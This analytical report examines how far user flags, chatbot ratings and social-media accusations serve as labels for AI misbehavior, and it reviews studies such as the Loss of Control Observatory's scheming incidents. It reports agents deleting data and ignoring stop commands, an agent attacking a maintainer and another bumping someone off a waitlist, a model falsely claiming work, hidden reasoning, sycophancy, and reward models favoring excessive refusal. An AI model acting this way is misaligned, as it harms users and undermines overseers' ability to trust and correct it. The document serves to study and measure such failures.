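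The raters in this study disagreed, but none of them was necessarily wrong. An LGBTQ+ rater may notice a threat that others miss, or may apply a stricter standard to the same words. If LGBTQ+ raters are noticing threats that others miss, a majority vote among five random raters would often discard the best-informed label. Majority labels also fit individuals badly. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave some comments a 90% likelihood of being toxic, but only half of the raters agreed. Choosing a separate toxicity cutoff for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by 22%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals rather than between demographic groups.

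These were paid raters who had to judge every comment they saw. People who flag voluntarily also differ in how often they bother to flag, so their flags probably vary more than the raters' judgments.

### Flags by arrangement

Coordinated flags violate the assumption that reports are independent. Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had flagged posts because friends asked them to, sometimes in a group chat. Most looked at the post and decided for themselves, but one said he might flag it "without even checking it". Another interviewee described colleagues who lost their accounts after hostile users together reported them for invented offenses such as spam.

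Users also organize larger campaigns. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, where fans of celebrities publicly organized to report critical posts. Etienne and Çelebi cite an investigation of accounts in Pakistan that used mass reporting to silence critics. But coordinated flags can be correct. Fans of Taylor Swift reported sexual deepfakes of her on X in large numbers because they felt responsible for protecting her.

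A sudden burst of reports is therefore a reason to review a post, but only weak evidence of what the review will find. None of these sources measures what share of flags is coordinated. The interviews can't provide an estimate because the interviewees admitted to flagging at a friend's request but not to any misuse.

### How platforms have responded

Facebook responded by using flags as inputs to a detector and taking the detector's labels from fact-checkers. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* describes a model that predicts whether a fact-checker would call a post false. The model's inputs include user flags, skeptical comments and the history of the page that shared the post. One of the company's product managers explained, "There are no clean signals about false news." A flag alone doesn't send a post to fact-checkers, because the user may just disagree with the post or dislike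 the person who posted it.

With this design, the model can learn how much weight to give a flag in different circumstances. If users often flag accurate posts about some topic, the model will learn from the fact-checkers' verdicts to discount those flags. But fact-checkers mostly see posts that the model has selected. If a type of falsehood attracts no flags and triggers none of the other signals, they will rarely review it, and the model will have few verdicts to learn from.

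Etienne and Çelebi propose weighting each report by the reporter's past record, which they expect to predict false news better than the number of reports does. They didn't test this, and a single score per person has the weaknesses already described for label models. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whose flags should count most. Some wanted platforms to favor people with good reporting histories, others wanted priority for celebrities with large audiences, and others thought every user's flag should count equally.

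Community Notes addresses partisan bias directly by requiring agreement between opposing camps. Meta launched its own version in April 2025, and TikTok added a similar system called Footnotes a few months later to supplement its professional fact-checking. The politically motivated users who write many of the notes don't seem to undermine the process. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a later version of *Harnessing Partisan Motives*, reports that these users also do well at rating other people's notes.

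Agreement takes time, however, and is rare on some topics. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, analyzed more than a year of Community Notes data and concluded that the system is often slow to respond to fast-spreading falsehoods. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* attributes this to the same features that make the notes credible, and finds the system less effective on polarizing topics. If used as training labels, such notes would include few false accusations but miss many cases, especially on the most divisive subjects.

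Platforms can also rely on trusted flaggers, whom they or a regulator select for their expertise. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators give this status to organizations that are competent, accurate and independent of the platforms. Platforms must prioritize these organizations' reports of illegal content, and regulators can revoke the status. Expert reports should be more precise than ordinary flags, but they cover only the illegal content that each organization looks for.

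### Flags against an AI system

Partisan bias could affect flags on an AI system's replies even though the system belongs to no political faction. The comments in Enock and colleagues' experiments had no usernames, so participants were reacting to what a comment said about their group, not to who wrote it. Martel and colleagues likewise sorted headlines and tweets by which party they favored. A chatbot's reply can also criticize a user's party or correct a belief that the user's side holds. Users would plausibly flag such replies too often and fail to flag some false ones that favor their side.

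The differences between raters should carry over too, since Kumar and colleagues' participants judged comments purely by their text. The problems with categories and effort should also carry over. A user who wants to report that an AI agent falsely claimed to have run a test may find only "inaccurate" or "unhelpful" on the form. If the company never responds to such reports, the user may stop submitting them. Jealousy, personal grudges and fear of retaliation should matter less, because there is no human author.

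The largest difference between social media and chatbots is the size of the audience. Many people can see the same post, while usually only one user sees a chatbot's reply. If each viewer independently has a 20% chance of reporting a harmful item, a post with ten viewers has an 89% chance of getting at least one flag, but a reply with one viewer has only a 20% chance. A large audience on social media therefore compensates for viewers who notice a problem and don't report it, though it wouldn't help with falsehoods that nobody recognizes.

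Several of the platforms' methods also can't be applied directly to a reply that only one person has read, because they involve counting reports, comparing the categories that different people chose, or checking whether opposing camps agree. With the user's permission, an AI company could show flagged conversations to a varied group of reviewers. That would help identify false accusations, but the reviewers might not know what the original user knew, such as whether the agent's work was finished.

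Users may also have less motive to flag a private AI reply. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees considered it every user's duty to flag harmful posts, and they often wanted to protect other people who might see the posts. Removing a private reply protects nobody else, so a user with that motive would have to believe that a report could improve the system's future behavior.

Coordinated flagging would also work differently, because organizers couldn't direct people to a shared post. They could instead circulate a prompt and ask everyone to flag whatever the chatbot replied. Each report would then concern a different conversation and come from a different account, so the campaign could look like independent evidence of a widespread problem. Grouping reports with similar prompts would reveal simple campaigns, but it would also group reports from users who had independently run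 into the same fault.

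## What chatbot ratings and complaints measure

A chatbot rating mostly records whether the user was pleased. Misbehavior often displeases users, so a complaint is some evidence of it. But correct behavior can displease them too, and there is some misbehavior that they like or don't notice.

Users give explicit feedback through dedicated controls, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji reactions or report forms. Developers infer implicit feedback from users' other behavior, such as rephrasing a question, correcting a reply or leaving.

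### What each signal records

| Signal | What it records most directly | Main weakness as a label for misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Displeasure with a reply | Correct refusals and unwelcome facts also displease |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Pleasure or gratitude | Flattery and false reassurance also please |
| Report | An objection that fits a category on the form | Few users file one |
| Correction | A specific error that the user noticed | The user may be wrong or may have changed the request |
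| Rephrasing | A reply that didn't meet the request | The request may have been unclear |
| Leaving | The end of the conversation | Satisfied users leave too |

Corrections come closest to tracking misbehavior, because they usually name an error that somebody else can check.

Explicit ratings are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, the 100,000 hearts in their training data represent about 100 million messages. They also found that when the share of thumbs-down in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active a week later were 7% lower. This is good evidence that a thumbs-down measures displeasure, but it doesn't show whether the reply was false or harmful.

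Implicit feedback is more common, but how common depends on the definition. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It labeled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. They counted any rephrased request or request for missing detail as feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for explicit approval or disapproval.

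Finding the feedback automatically adds errors. On the conversations that Liu and colleagues had read, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was not feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but its labels would still combine the user's mistakes with the classifier's.

Interviews suggest why it is hard to interpret a user rephrasing a request or leaving a conversation. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked 16 chatbot users what they did when a conversation went wrong. Half described repeating or rewording the request. Others started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot or fixed the answer themselves. A user might do any of these things after a serious falsehood or a trivial misunderstanding. The most common problem, mentioned by ten of the 16, was the chatbot losing track of the context, which few people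 would call misbehavior.

### Complaints about correct refusals

In the patterned example, users often flagged the chatbot for correctly refusing a request. Peng and colleagues found such complaints in real conversations and measured how they affect a model trained on them. They built a set of 186,000 replies, each labeled by how satisfied the user seemed in the next message. They then used a language model to find negative labels on correct refusals, and fixed 572 of them, about 0.3% of the set.

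They used the labels to train a reward model of the kind developers use to train chatbots. With the repaired labels, the reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without the repair. Guessing would be right half the time. Random errors in 0.3% of labels would have made almost no difference. The repaired errors probably did so much damage because they all concerned one kind of reply, and the data contained few other labels for that kind.

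But the repair lowered the share of correct choices on harmless requests, which the chatbot should answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The unrepaired model had learned to favor answering almost regardless of the request, and the repaired one favored refusing too often. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, because a step unrelated to refusals also changed the results. When Peng and colleagues kept the repair but left out 12,310 positive labels inferred from neighboring messages, the score on harmful requests fell to 68.3%.

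In the data that Han and colleagues used, every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if it hadn't annoyed the user. Users rarely gave refusals a heart, so the reward model penalized some valid refusals. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety score to offset the bias.

Liu and colleagues found that refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, which seems to contradict this, but their sample had too few refusals to detect even a large difference. Refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat replies they sampled, so each group of 1,000 had fewer than ten. Their result does show that refusals account for a small part of all complaints, which fits the 0.3% that Peng and colleagues repaired.

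Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised models for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage the models to go further. A detector trained with praised replies as examples of good behavior would learn from these cases that such compliance is acceptable.

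### Friendly endings, types of task and earlier turns

Meta tried several user signals while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The researchers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target, for reasons that would also apply to a misbehavior detector.

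Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. They also tended to reward a good answer but not the clarifying questions that had led to it, so the predictor favored long replies over questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A detector trained on thumbs-down ratings could likewise learn to raise an alarm whenever the user was already angry.

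The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and users give a thumbs-down to 1% of replies in one and 5% in the other. A detector that only recognized the task, without evaluating the replies, would have an AUC of 0.67 against the ratings. Comparing replies only within the same task, as Jiang and colleagues did with programming problems, would reduce the AUC to 0.50.

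Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, then tested them with real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Score from a separate helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon, in one case as a reply to a greeting. The two versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

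The reward model predicted hearts well. It had an AUC of 0.85 on new conversations, and its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts users gave them. But Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Testing it only against user reactions would not have revealed this weakness.

Disagreement among trained annotators did less harm than these patterns. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. A model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair was right on 71.0% of the pairs where all three annotators agreed. A model trained only on unanimous verdicts did no better (70.9%), and an untrained model scored 66.8%. When they tested the same models against single verdicts, the scores were 60.2%, 59.0% and 59.0% respectively, so the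 gain from training nearly vanished. This is roughly what theory predicts for random errors, which do more harm in a test set than in a large training set.

### Sycophancy as a labeling error

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering falsehood, the rating accurately records the user's reaction but wrongly labels the chatbot's behavior as good.

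OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings probably affected a deployed model. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

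OpenAI's checks before release included a trial with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The company had used similar ratings to train and evaluate the model, so the evaluation was likely to miss harmful behavior that users enjoyed.

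The update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations, so the case is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI's assessment that user feedback had likely amplified the problem was only an early one. The company still considers this feedback useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its initial explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

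Users usually rate a reply before its consequences are clear. In a study of Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found more thumbs-up ratings in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or choices. They also looked for cases where the harm had happened. In about 50 of them, users had sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that the chatbot drafted. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept the beliefs.

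The ratings followed the same pattern. Users rated conversations less favorably than average if they had acted against their own values, and more favorably if they had come to believe something false. Someone who believes a falsehood has no reason to complain about it. The study could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so it may have missed people who changed their minds later, and their original ratings would still be in the data.

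### Errors that nobody reports

Falsehoods that flatter no one can also go unreported. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants used a chatbot to look up information. When its initial answer was wrong, the odds that a participant found the correct answer were 31% lower for each additional unit of trust in the chatbot and 51% higher for each additional unit of chatbot literacy. Complaints about false answers therefore probably come mostly from skeptical and experienced users. If trusting users ask about different subjects than other users do, falsehoods on those subjects will be especially rare among the complaints.

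Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said that they checked answers only superficially, or pasted them without checking when they were short of time. Users who noticed a problem didn't always report it. Four of the five inexperienced users were uneasy that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear, but that group hadn't known they could give feedback. In a second study, with 20 participants, an interface with built-in feedback aids led to more frequent and better feedback than standard ChatGPT did. So some cases are missed because of the interface, but a better feedback form still can't collect complaints about errors that users don't notice.

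The number of complaints is a poor measure of whether a model is improving, because users can only flag the falsehoods they notice. Suppose an old model's answers contain 100 falsehoods, and users notice 80 of them. A new model's answers contain 150 more convincing falsehoods, and users notice 30. If users flag a tenth of what they notice, flags fall from 8 to 3 while falsehoods rise by half.

In the feedback data from Claude.ai, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, judgments or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether this was because the models had changed, users had come to trust them more, or different people had started giving feedback.

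### The dispute over whether complaints are useful

Researchers disagree about whether complaints in ordinary conversations can improve a model. Improving a model is a different use of complaints from labeling misbehavior, but the two are related because a complaint that identifies a real fault should help fix it.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new versions of replies that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint. A reward model given both the original request and the complaint rated the version written using the complaint higher in 48% of comparisons. When the reward model was given only the request, that share fell to 19%.

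They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new replies of each kind. The table gives the results for replies based on WildChat, including a control group from randomly chosen conversations. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Replies used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
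|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, written after reading them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions but hurt on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated. Learning to guess at such wishes may make a model follow precise requests less closely.

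Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is how researchers judge the results. They took 500 good answers to hard questions and planted errors in each in four ways. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the error. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

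The judge also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. The last column shows how often it chose the revision made with the complaint, counting only cases where that revision resolved the issue and the other didn't. Ties counted as mistakes.

| Model and type of complaint | Resolved without complaint | Resolved with complaint | Judge right in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
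| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think judges overlook errors they couldn't fix themselves. To test this, they gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the correct revision in 88% of cases when it could fix the error unaided, and in 72% when it had needed the complaint. If this holds for real complaints, users supply information that a model judge can't replace.

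Most of the information in a complaint is in its wording. Complaints that said only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of errors resolved by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. That is roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. Ordinary ratings may help even less, since every simulated complaint was justified.

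The results for real complaints are much less certain. Before the test, a language model removed every complaint that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left 47.9% of them. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' standard, about half of the complaints didn't identify a general fault in the reply, which supports Liu and colleagues' description of raw feedback as noisy.

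The measure of success also favors the revisions made with complaints. A revision succeeds if it addresses the complaint, and only one of the two models' attempts was made with access to that complaint. If the user was mistaken, a revision that repeated the mistake could still count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real conversations.

Human checks also give reason for doubt. The kappa between annotators and the resolution judge was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Kappa can be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, so the annotators may still have usually agreed with the judge. But the judge's verdicts also determine which cases are decisive, so the figures of 34% and 54% are unreliable too. Annotators found the long revisions too difficult to compare directly, and they couldn't rule out that a revision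 had introduced new errors.

The experiment with planted errors is therefore the stronger evidence. It shows that an accurate and specific complaint helps a model fix its answer, and that a model judge often fails to recognize the improvement. It doesn't show how often real complaints are accurate, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on them, so Liu and colleagues' poor results on complex requests remain unexplained. GPT-4 scored those results and may also have missed improvements, but nobody has tested whether that explains the poor scores.

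Written corrections are a better source of labels for training a misbehavior detector than thumbs-down ratings, if someone separates claims of error from personal preferences. A model judge can do much of that sorting. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked 165 verdicts, a human reviewer accepted 86%. It is harder to decide whether a claimed error is real, and a judge that rejects complaints it can't confirm may discard the ones about errors it would have missed itself.

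## Public accusations against AI systems as a source of labels

Some users post their complaints on social media, with a screenshot as evidence. Outsiders can collect these accusations without an AI company's help and can cover every company's models at once. But the accusations come only from people who noticed something, thought it worth telling strangers about and were free to publish it.

The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report that the observatory's prototype found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count "scheming-related" behavior, which can be misaligned but not covert, as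 when an agent openly disobeys its user, or covert but not misaligned.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

To match the search, a post had to mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It also had to contain a term for misconduct, such as "goal misgeneralization", or an expression of shock, such as "yikes". A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9. The researchers accepted posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

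| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts passing the screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging posts about the same event matters because one event can attract many of them. In February 2026, an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. Of the 895 accepted posts, 112 are about that event.

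Software did most of the merging, by grouping posts with similar summaries and then joining groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days. This wrongly combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data, which a later review separated. But the review wrongly counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although the paper describes two of them as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of several companies' agents.

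### How the scorer handles doubtful accusations

The scoring prompt excludes complaints about refusals that follow the developer's policy, political bias, behavior that the user deliberately provoked, and long role-plays about machine consciousness, because these would otherwise produce false accusations. If the scorer is unsure between two scores, it has to choose the lower one.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tried to keep out fakes, exaggerations and ordinary errors. To exclude fakes, the prompt rejects jokes, memes and promotions, and requires a transcript or screenshot. Links to shared conversations are hard to forge because the AI company hosts them, but anyone can edit a screenshot, so a careful forgery could pass. To limit exaggeration, the prompt lowers the score when context is missing or the user may have misread what happened. If a post could show either scheming or an ordinary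 error, the prompt requires the scorer to assume an error.

A score of 4 means innocent explanations remain plausible. A score of 5 means they are less plausible than scheming-related ones, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the post has credibility problems. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left only 182. A well-documented minor offense and a poorly documented serious one can also get the same score, though they are very different examples for a detector to learn from.

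Some cases that passed the rules still look like ordinary errors. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive after being told to clear the cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as a misinterpretation and acknowledge that, in general, limited ability may better explain the most harmful incidents. Even if every transcript were genuine and complete, people would still disagree about what counts as deception.

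Confessions are another weak point, because a sycophantic model may confess to a motive it never had. In several of the paper's examples, the evidence of a motive is what the AI said when its user confronted it. One agent, for instance, recommended a design that kept it in charge and later attributed this to a "control bias". The prompt's list of common false positives doesn't mention confessions.

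Claude Opus 4.6 also scored accusations against Claude, including one that Opus 4.6 itself had falsely claimed to save files. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that model judges overrated weaker models from their own company, so Opus 4.6 may have judged Claude too leniently or found its excuses unusually convincing. Nobody has tested this, so the counts are currently a poor basis for comparing companies.

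### What a test on 52 posts can show

To test the scorer, Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, including examples of the behaviors they wanted to find and posts that only matched the search terms. Two experts scored each post. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

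Nine language models then scored the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77.

The model may not have done better than the experts. For most posts, the consensus was the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels part of each expert's error. A third expert as good as the other two would reach about 0.76 against that average. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also tends to exaggerate the winner's score.

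Weighted kappa is a poor measure of agreement near the cutoff, and it depends even less on the difficult cases when a test has many obvious ones. Suppose two reviewers both give 26 posts a 0, and each tosses a coin between 4 and 5 for another 26. For about half of the uncertain posts, one reviewer would accept the post and the other would reject it, yet their kappa would be about 0.98.

The test also can't measure how often the scorer accepts a post that it should reject, because the 52 posts were picked by hand and don't have the same mix of cases as the 183,420 that the scorer had to judge. There was a good reason to pick them by hand, since a random sample of 52 screened posts would probably contain no accepted ones. But even if all 52 had been random innocent posts and the scorer had rejected every one, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.6% at the 95% confidence level.

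The scorer accepted only 0.49% of posts, so the actual rate can't be higher than that, but rates below that limit still have very different consequences. The table assumes that about 183,000 of the screened posts contain no genuine incident.

| False positives per 1,000 innocent posts | Posts wrongly accepted | Posts correctly accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 803 | 90% |
| 1 | 183 | 712 | 80% |
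| 2 | 366 | 529 | 59% |
| 3 | 549 | 346 | 39% |
| 4 | 732 | 163 | 18% |

A scorer that rejects 99.7% of innocent posts could therefore produce a set of accusations that is mostly wrong. To show that it wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent posts, researchers would need to test about 3,000 of them without finding an error. Having experts review 100 random posts from the accepted set would be easier, and would measure the set's precision to within about 10 percentage points. Shaffer Shane and colleagues read some incidents themselves, but concentrated on those with high scores or behaviors of special interest.

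### Whether misbehavior rose fivefold

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that more talk about AI doesn't fully explain this rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and the number of negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents also coincided with the release of several agents that were more capable than earlier ones.

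A constant false positive rate would not explain the rise. At 1 per 1,000, false positives would account for about 31 of the first 65 incidents and 53 of the last 319. Genuine incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold. The rise would be smaller if the scorer's false positive rate had increased, perhaps because users were posting more convincing screenshots. If that rate had risen from 1 to 4 per 1,000, genuine incidents would have risen from 34 to about 105, or threefold.

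The paper's regression analysis also supports a smaller figure. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjustment and about 27% a month after adjustment for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts. The adjusted rate compounds to a 2.6-fold rise between the midpoints of the first and last periods. This trend is still statistically significant, so something changed besides the volume of discussion.

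Wider use of agents could explain the rise in incidents. If people ran three times as many agent sessions, each as risky as before, incidents would triple, while the number of general complaints about AI might hardly change. Neither comparison in the paper measures how much people use agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this explanation is possible, and say that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

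The evidence that users post may also have improved. A coding agent leaves a log of its commands and edits, but when a chatbot lies, there may be no evidence beyond the false statement itself. As people switch from chatbots to agents, more of their accusations could meet the scorer's standard of proof even if the rate of misbehavior stayed the same. Because 74% of incidents were exactly at the cutoff, slightly better evidence could change the count substantially.

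Users' reporting habits may also have changed. The posts about Yue's emails appeared over 17 days within the final period. After seeing a story like this, users may watch their own agents more closely and expect others to be interested in what they find.

Counts from summer 2026 are a further reason for caution. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). The daily rate rose from 5.3 to 9.9, but the study had already found 10.0 a day in February and March, so July mostly reversed an earlier fall. The 30 days to August 7, however, set a record of 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

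Changes in how AI systems behave do not easily explain both the fall and the recovery. Publicity may account for part of the recovery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses several cases that became public in the weeks before August 6, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions against real systems. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to speak publicly.

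The mix of cases may be changing too. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory rated a growing proportion of incidents as more severe, although most did no significant harm. In one of the milder cases, an OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. Someone who loses a place this way probably wouldn't know that an AI system was responsible, so the accusation would probably have to come from the user who benefited.

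### What reaches the news

Other collections draw on news reports, which tend to cover different kinds of cases. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, while the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July alone. The largest group in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) is scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 entries concern agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, and some of those involve criminals using AI against other people.

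The database's counts also reflect what its editors chose to research. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search for earlier cases there, which produced a cluster of entries. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Entries can also appear long after the event. The deletion of Yue's emails in February entered the database more than two months later, as part of this batch.

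Automated collection is faster, but it still depends on what journalists write about. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that finds incidents through a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, the monitor recorded more than 300 accusations as a single incident, in an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. By contrast, the Observatory's scorer gives a low score to any claim without a transcript, however many newspapers repeat it.

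News-based labels are especially unsuitable for training a detector of AI misbehavior because so many of them describe people misusing AI. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs a tracker that classifies the AI Incident Database's entries, says that about half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Such a system may do exactly what its user asks, as when a scammer clones someone's voice. A detector trained on these cases would learn to recognize fraud and deepfakes, but its training data would contain few examples of an agent deceiving its user.

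Experts who read the same news reports can disagree about how serious an incident was. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on labels for testing eight language models.

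Several models matched or exceeded human agreement on severity, but that agreement was low, at 0.31. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classification tasks.

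In the pilot, MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents used to write them, so the result may not hold for others. On tasks with one label per incident, changing one answer moves the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. The pilot shows that careful instructions can correct errors in how a model applies a category, but it doesn't show that model ratings are accurate across the database.

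MIT also warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. That may have contributed to the Observatory's 516 scores of 5, but if strong evidence is rare, we would also expect most accepted cases to score just above the cutoff.

### What the accusations can be used for

Public accusations are most useful for discovering kinds of misbehavior that researchers hadn't thought to test for. One confirmed case is enough to show that a behavior can occur, whatever the error rate in the rest of the set. In the Observatory's only incident with a score of 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. The evidence is much better than a screenshot alone, because the maintainer gave his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions, which had not explicitly called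 for such behavior.

Unconfirmed accusations can still suggest experiments. One screenshot appears to show Claude hiding part of its reasoning from a second model that summarized it for the user. Shaffer Shane and colleagues couldn't verify the screenshot, but researchers could try to reproduce the behavior under controlled conditions. A lack of accusations is weak evidence that a behavior doesn't occur. The Observatory found no clear cases of models giving a false account of their reasoning, perhaps because users rarely notice them.

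Trends in the number of public accusations can show when something deserves investigation. Estimating how often agents misbehave also requires the number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved. Developers have those records, and they may also know of many more cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026.

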